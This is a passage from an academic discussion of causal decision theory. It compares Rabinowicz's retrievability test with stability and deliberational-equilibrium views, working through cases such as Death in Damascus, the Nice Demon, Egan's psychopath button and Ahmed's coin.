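A defender of stability could accept this result. Harper argued that committing to an unstable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational, which is true of the right hand but not of the left. On this view, two acts with the same results can differ in whether committing to them gives the agent such evidence. The reply is consistent, but it gives up an assumption that causal decision theorists usually make. If the states settle everything that matters to the agent and he cannot influence them, a causal theorist has no obvious basis for preferring one of two acts with identical results, because causal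 expected utility calculated from the agent's present beliefs always gives them the same value.

### Retrievability

Rabinowicz's alternative to stability is retrievability. To test whether option A is retrievable, the agent assumes in turn that he will choose each of the alternatives and asks whether he would lose by switching to A. As reconstructed here, A is retrievable if U(A | B) is at least as great as U(B | B) for every alternative B. This reverses the test for stability, in which the agent assumes that he will choose A and asks whether he would gain by switching away.

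This reversal is enough to satisfy both conditions. If B has a better result than A in every state, switching from B to A is a loss, so A is not retrievable. If two options have the same result in every state, switching to one is worth as much as switching to the other, so either both are retrievable or neither is. The evidence that choosing A would provide no longer counts in A's favor, because the agent always judges A by the beliefs they would have if they chose something else.

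Retrievability also entails moderate stability. If an alternative B looks better than A on the assumption that the agent chooses A, moderate stability requires A to be at least as good as B on the assumption that he chooses B. A retrievable option meets this requirement for every alternative, whether or not the alternative looks better.

However, stability and retrievability do not entail each other. In Death in Damascus, neither city is stable but both are retrievable, because whichever city the man is going to choose, he would gain 10 by switching to the other. In the Nice Demon, both options are stable but neither is retrievable, because the agent would lose his prize by switching. The following table applies the tests to all the cases discussed so far.

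| Problem | Stable | Retrievable | Moderately stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Death in Damascus | None | Both cities | Both cities |
| Nice Demon | A and B | None | A and B |
| Shell Game | Shell 1 | None | All three shells |
| Dominance example | None | B | B |
| Rock, paper, scissors | None | None | None |
| Wooden and tin boxes | Wooden box with left hand; tin box | None | Wooden box with left hand; tin box |

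When there are only two options, a short calculation shows how the two properties are related. The agent's present probability for each state is an average of its probabilities given A and given B, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to choose each. The difference between the causal expected utilities of the options by his present beliefs is therefore

U(A) − U(B) = pr(A) × [U(A | A) − U(B | A)] + pr(B) × [U(A | B) − U(B | B)].

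A is stable if the first bracket is not negative and retrievable if the second is not negative. If A is both, as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem, its expected utility is at least as high as B's, however likely the agent thinks he is to choose A. If A has only one of these properties, which option has the higher expected utility can depend on what he expects to do. In the Nice Demon, the first bracket is 1 and the second is −2, so A has the higher expected utility only if the agent's probability of choosing it is above two thirds.

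The formula gives some support to Rabinowicz's suspicion of stability. A test for stability uses only the first bracket, as though the agent were already certain to choose A, but an agent who has not yet decided has no obvious reason to ignore the second bracket. With three or more options, the comparison between A and B also depends on how each would do if he were going to choose another option, so even an option that is both stable and retrievable may not have the highest expected utility.

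By the same reasoning, retrievability is only part of the comparison, and it would be a severe requirement on rational choice. It would rule out both prizes in the Nice Demon. In the Shell Game it would rule out shell 3, which pays $20, because an agent who was going to choose shell 1 would lose ten cents by switching to shell 3. It also would not always distinguish between options that seem to differ in merit. In the Mean Demon case both acts are retrievable, although one is certain to lose the agent 50 and the other 100.

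In the abstract of the 1989 paper, Rabinowicz does not endorse such a requirement. He says that replacing the demand for stability with a principle of retrievability would satisfy both dominance and indifference, and that the paper ends by discussing how retrievability relates to choiceworthiness and practical reason. Satisfying the two conditions is not enough to recommend the principle, because an agent who just maximises causal expected utility given his present beliefs also satisfies them.

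## Deliberation over time and later views on unstable choices

An agent who maximises causal expected utility by his present beliefs satisfies both of Rabinowicz's conditions, but those beliefs may change while he is deciding. In Skyrms's theory of this process, the agent evaluates his options, adjusts how inclined he is towards each, treats the adjustment as evidence and evaluates the options again.

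### Deliberation in steps

Harper (1993) explains the theory in *Dynamic Deliberation*. An undecided agent has some degree of inclination towards each option, and these inclinations are probabilities that add up to 1. The value of his undecided state, the "status quo", is the average of the options' current expected utilities, weighted by the inclinations. At each stage he adjusts the inclinations by a fixed rule. The rule "seeks the good" if it raises the inclination only towards options worth more than the status quo, and raises the total inclination towards all such options. The agent is in a deliberational equilibrium when further deliberation would not change his inclinations.

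Suppose the man in Damascus knows that Death's book is always right, and he is inclined 0.8 towards Aleppo. He therefore assigns probability 0.8 to the book naming Aleppo. If escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0, going to Aleppo has an expected value of 10 × 0.2 = 2 and staying in Damascus has an expected value of 10 × 0.8 = 8. The expected value of the status quo is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2.

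One of Skyrms's rules comes from a construction that the mathematician John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. It depends on each option's gain, the amount by which its utility exceeds the status quo. An option worth less than the status quo has a gain of zero. A caution constant k controls the size of the steps, which are smaller when k is larger:

new inclination = (k × old inclination + the option's gain) / (k + the sum of all gains).

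Staying has a gain of 4.8 and going has none. If k is 10, the inclination towards Aleppo falls to (10 × 0.8 + 0) / (10 + 4.8), or about 0.54. Aleppo is now worth about 4.6 and Damascus about 5.4, so the next step is much smaller and brings the inclination to about 0.52. Further steps bring it ever closer to 0.5, where both cities are worth 5 and the man has no reason to change his inclinations.

A less cautious man might never reach equilibrium. If k is 1, the first step lowers his inclination to about 0.14, and it ends up swinging between about 0.11 and 0.89. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, although continuous adjustment always leads to equilibrium in Death in Damascus. Another of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin rule, multiplies each inclination by the ratio of the option's utility to the status quo. Here that gives 0.8 × 2 / 3.2 = 0.5, so the man reaches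 the same equilibrium in one step.

Rabinowicz's tests, by contrast, compare the options assuming the agent has finished deliberating. But the two approaches are closely related. Under a rule that seeks the good, full inclination towards an option is an equilibrium exactly when the option is stable. With only two options, retrievability describes what happens at full inclination towards the other option. If an agent who was going to choose B would gain by switching to A, deliberation leads him away from B and towards A.

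In Death in Damascus, the man would gain by switching from either city to the other, so deliberation leads him away from both. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable and retrievable, and deliberation leads to it from any starting point. In the Nice Demon, both options are stable and neither is retrievable, so deliberation leads to A if the agent's initial inclination towards A is above two thirds and to B if it is below.

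Harper objects that deliberation can also lead to a poor equilibrium from a starting point that seems quite neutral. In his example, one player can take a sure payoff of 0.6 or make one of two moves, L and R. If he chooses L or R, a second player must respond with l or r without seeing which he chose. L gives the first player 1 if the response is l and 0 if it is r, while R gives him 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The second player does better by answering L with l and R with r.

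If both players start evenly inclined among their options, L and R are each worth 0.5 to the first player, so he drifts towards the sure 0.6. Since he remains equally inclined towards L and R, the second player never has a reason to prefer either response. Yet R is a poor choice for the first player, because the best answer to it leaves him with 0.2. If the second player realises this, he will take any move to be L and answer with l, and the first player can get 1. Harper concludes that the theory needs an account of which starting inclinations are reasonable. Rabinowicz's tests avoid this problem because they do not use starting inclinations.

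### When stability is a sound guide

In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms asks whether aiming for a stable option can lead an agent to a choice that is not the best one. It cannot in the simplest case, where the agent picks a stable option and updates his beliefs on having picked it. By the definition of stability, the option is best given his new beliefs. But deliberation might also change how strongly he thinks his acts indicate the states, and an option that was stable at first might then become unstable.

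Skyrms proves that a stable option still has the highest causal expected utility at the moment of action if two conditions hold. The option must be stable for some stretch of time leading up to the act, and the probabilities of the states given each act must change continuously. Suppose that some alternative is better when the agent acts. He is by then certain of what he is choosing, so the alternative is also better on the assumption that he makes this choice. Since the probabilities change continuously, it must already have been better on that assumption shortly before. The chosen option was then not stable, which contradicts the first condition.

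This result shows that a stable choice will not look like a mistake when the agent makes it, but not that he should insist on one. Both options in the Nice Demon meet the conditions, so the result does not help him choose between them. If an agent foresees that no option is stable, Skyrms thinks he "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the option with the highest current expected utility, even though he expects to regret it. Skyrms credits this advice to Rabinowicz's *Ratifiability and stability*.

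Skyrms also describes a game of the kind Rabinowicz had discussed, in which stability leads to an odd choice. Each of two players has three options and cannot randomise. If they know enough about each other's reasoning, only the middle option is stable for each of them. But each player's other two options both do at least as well as the middle one whatever the other player does, and sometimes better. Stability can therefore require an option that does worse than another in some states and better in none, though it never permits one that does worse than another in every state.

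Jeffrey and Eells hoped that deliberation would bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement by the time the agent acts. Skyrms uses the Nice Demon to show that this does not always happen. The agent begins certain that the demon is right and must stay certain throughout, or someone could sell him a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The evidential values of A and B therefore remain 1 and 2. But their causal expected utilities are 1 and 0 if he settles on A, and 0 and 2 if he settles on B, so the theories never agree about both options. Skyrms grants that a defender could deny that a rational agent would have these starting beliefs.

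### Whether the evidence from a choice should count

Rabinowicz's charge of wishful acting depends on whether the evidence a choice would provide may count for or against making it. Sobel (1990), in *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason*, distinguishes two disagreements here. One is about whether the relevant beliefs are those an agent has just before he acts or those he has at the time of acting. The other is about whether a rational act must maximise expected utility, be stable, or both.

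Both answers about timing have a problem. The beliefs an agent has when he acts come too late to guide him unless he can foresee them. But if he relies on his earlier beliefs, he may know that he is about to give them up.

Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which it is hard to ignore the evidence that an agent's choice provides. The agent can open a white box or a black one. He thinks the white box is equally likely to contain a million dollars or one dollar, so its expected payoff is $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But if he chooses the white box, the predictor has almost certainly put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black box. Schwarz thinks a rational agent should take this into account. Rabinowicz could reply, as he did for the travellers, that the agent now thinks the million may well be there and that choosing the white box will not remove it. That reply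 is less persuasive here, because the agent is nearly certain that he will leave with a dollar if he acts on it.

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow (2020) proposes a compromise in which the agent should heed news that an option would make things worse and ignore any other news that choosing it would provide. In Newcomb's problem, the good news that the opaque box is full would not count in favour of taking one box, since that choice does not fill the box.

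The condition of indifference seems to pose a problem for this proposal. In the example of the wooden and tin boxes, opening the wooden box with the right hand, but not the left, would indicate that the prize is in the tin box, and so that opening the wooden box makes things worse. An agent who takes this evidence into account would therefore have a reason to prefer his left hand, although either hand gives him the same result in every state.

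Joyce (2012), in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, also counts the evidence, but he requires the agent to take in all of it before making a binding choice. As Armendt explains, Joyce holds that an agent must use any relevant information he can get for free. In an unstable problem, deliberation keeps supplying such information until the agent reaches equilibrium. At equilibrium, the man in Damascus regards the two cities as equally good and may pick either. He will have grounds for regret once he has picked, but Joyce thinks a choice one will regret can still be rational.

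Podgorski (2020), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, objects that this doesn't tell the man what to do, because at equilibrium he has only a belief about what he will do. Joyce can reply that making a decision just is forming a certain kind of self-fulfilling belief, but this view of decisions is controversial.

Schwarz raises another objection. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. If the man commits himself to a city, he has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, but if he deliberates until he is equally inclined towards each city, he is certain to die. Armendt thinks Joyce would allow the man to stop early if deliberating is harmful enough. But then something other than equilibrium must guide his choice.

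Armendt himself thinks no equilibrium is needed. At every moment the agent should prefer whichever option has the highest causal expected utility by his beliefs at that moment. He may stop deliberating because he is tired or has other things to do, and the rational choice is then the one his current beliefs favour. Since the exact equilibrium can be hard to find, Armendt suggests that an agent who recognises an unstable problem should "just pick" one of the options.

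A critic might object that this advice changes as soon as the agent starts to follow it. Armendt replies that the new advice updates the old in light of new information, as a good adviser's would. The reply is fair when the information comes from outside the agent's deliberation. In Death in Damascus, however, accepting the advice gives the agent evidence against it, so he can predict that any advice he accepts will change.

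Podgorski also finds it odd that what the agent should do depends on what he expects to do. If a man in Aleppo knows that he is lazy and will probably stay there, he has evidence that Death will look for him in Aleppo. His present beliefs then favour going to Damascus, but his laziness seems a strange reason to go. The same objection applies to the advice that Skyrms credits to Rabinowicz.

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) examines a related argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who deny that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for his own options. They understand probabilities in terms of the bets a person would accept. Someone deciding whether to go to Aleppo can guarantee that he wins a bet on going by going. His willingness to bet therefore depends on what he would win and how much he wants to go, not on the odds. If Spohn and Levi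 are right, an agent cannot have the inclinations that Skyrms's theory starts with. The tests for stability and retrievability, however, need only the probability of each state given each option.

### The button and the coin

Two cases can be used to compare these views. Both appeared after Rabinowicz's paper, so the retrievability results below come from applying the reconstructed test and are not his own.

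In one case from Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), an agent can press a button that would kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not enough to die for it, and he thinks hardly anyone but a psychopath would press the button. Let refraining be worth 0, a world without psychopaths 10 and his own death −90. Suppose his probability of being a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he refrains. The expected value of pressing is then 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85 on the assumption that he presses, and 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5 on the assumption that he refrains.

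Neither option is stable. If the agent is going to press, he would do better to refrain, and if he is going to refrain, he can expect to gain 5 by pressing. For the same reason, both options are retrievable. Retrievability therefore does not favour refraining, although Egan thinks that pressing is clearly irrational.

The deliberational approach does not favour refraining either. At equilibrium the agent is strongly inclined to refrain, with an inclination to press of only 1/18, but both options are then worth 0, so neither is better and he may pick either one.

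Armendt responds to a similar case of Egan's, in which Mary considers whether to shoot a rival. She knows that a brain lesion causes both attempted murder and bad aim. At first she is confident that she will not shoot, so she thinks she lacks the lesion and would hit her target. But when she leans towards shooting, she has reason to think that she has the lesion and would miss. Armendt suggests that those who think she should refrain stop following her deliberation at this point. If she now leans towards refraining, she again has reason to think that she would hit her target.

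This may explain some of the intuition, but the stakes also differ greatly. In the button case, an agent who presses expects to be 85 worse off than if he had refrained, while one who refrains expects to miss out on only 5. Joyce suggests that people's aversion to losses may be influencing their judgment. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, also defends causal decision theory, arguing that Egan's objection fails if the agent's options are intentions.

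The other case comes from Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014). The man facing Death may go to Aleppo or Damascus, or pay a small fee to let a coin decide. Death can predict his choice among these three options but not how the coin will land. If surviving is worth 100 and the fee is 1, the expected utilities are as follows.

| | Given that he chooses Aleppo | Given that he chooses Damascus | Given that he pays for the coin |
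|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Go to Damascus | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pay for the coin | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Paying for the coin seems sensible, since it gives him an even chance of escaping someone who would otherwise certainly find him. But the coin is not a stable option, because a man who has chosen it would do better to choose a city and save the fee. The cities are not stable either. All three options are retrievable, so retrievability gives no reason to prefer the coin.

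Maximising causal expected utility rules out the coin. Whatever the man believes about where Death will be, at least one city is worth 50 or more to him, and the coin is worth only 49. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

Weirich's rule does better in both cases. Every option is weakly stable, so the rule selects the one with the highest utility on the assumption that the agent chooses it. That option is refraining in the button case and the coin in Ahmed's. The result is the same if the rule requires moderate rather than weak stability. But Rabinowicz could object that this final step still treats what a choice would indicate as a reason to make it. The coin scores well because choosing it would not be evidence that Death is waiting in the city where it sends the agent.

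### Later parallels to retrievability

Some recent theories measure how unstable an option is, so that they can distinguish between options that all fail the test. Barnett (2022), in *Graded Ratifiability*, argues that one unstable option can be preferable to another. Podgorski starts from a similar idea for choices between two options. The agent should choose A over B if

U(A | A) − U(B | A) > U(B | B) − U(A | B).

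Each side measures how much better an option is than its rival on the assumption that the agent chooses it. Rearranging the terms reveals a close connection with Rabinowicz's tests:

[U(A | A) − U(B | A)] + [U(A | B) − U(B | B)] > 0.

The first bracket measures how well A does in the stability test, and the second how well it does in the retrievability test. Podgorski's rule gives them equal weight, so it gives the same verdict as causal expected utility for an agent equally inclined towards both options. In the button case, refraining scores −5 in the first bracket and 85 in the second, so the rule favours refraining. It also favours the coin over each city, with scores of −1 and 49.

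Podgorski's rule can reject the option that would be better news. Suppose a predictor put $10,000 in box A if he expected the agent to choose A. If he expected the agent to choose B, he put $1,000 in box B and a million dollars in the agent's bank account. Evidential decision theory recommends B. Podgorski's rule selects A, because taking A gets the agent $10,000 more than taking B if he is going to choose A, while taking B gets him only $1,000 more than taking A if he is going to choose B.

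The rule is hard to extend to three or more options. One could score each option by adding up its utilities on the assumption that the agent chooses each of the options in turn, but Podgorski shows that adding a terrible option can then change the result. In his example, dying in Aleppo is worth 100 because the agent's friends are there, and dying in Damascus is worth 0. Escaping Death is worth 1,000, or 1,100 in Aleppo. With only these two cities, Aleppo scores 100 + 1,100 = 1,200 and Damascus scores 0 + 1,000 = 1,000.

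Podgorski then adds Babylon, where Death's brother would torture and kill the agent. If Death predicts that the agent will go to Babylon, he leaves the killing to his brother and holidays in Aleppo. Aleppo now scores 1,300 and Damascus 2,000, although nobody would choose Babylon. A poor third option caused a similar problem for Weirich's rule in the dominance example. Podgorski proposes comparing the options in pairs, like competitors in a tournament, and choosing by the overall results.

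In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the principle that an agent may always choose an option he knows to be best. In the Nice Demon case, an agent who chooses A knows that he gets 1 and that B would have given him nothing, yet Podgorski's rule requires B. A demand for retrievability would face the same objection, since it rules out both A and B. Podgorski mentions a variant of his rule that allows both options when both are stable, which avoids the conflict in this case.

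These theories parallel Rabinowicz's proposal but are not replies to it. Podgorski cites Rabinowicz's 2002 paper on self-prediction but not *Stable and Retrievable Options*, and Armendt does not mention Rabinowicz. Few authors seem to have discussed retrievability. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists seven citations of the 1989 paper and 92 of Egan's.

The demand for stability still has defenders. Herlitz (2020), in *Stable and unstable choices*, discusses a man who wants strawberry ice cream until he chooses it, then wants chocolate until he chooses that, and then wants strawberry again. Herlitz proposes a general condition to capture the intuition that this man is irrational. But he learns nothing new about the ice cream by choosing a flavour, whereas the man in Death in Damascus changes his mind because his choice is evidence of where Death will be. One can therefore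 think the ice cream customer irrational without requiring stability of the man in Damascus.
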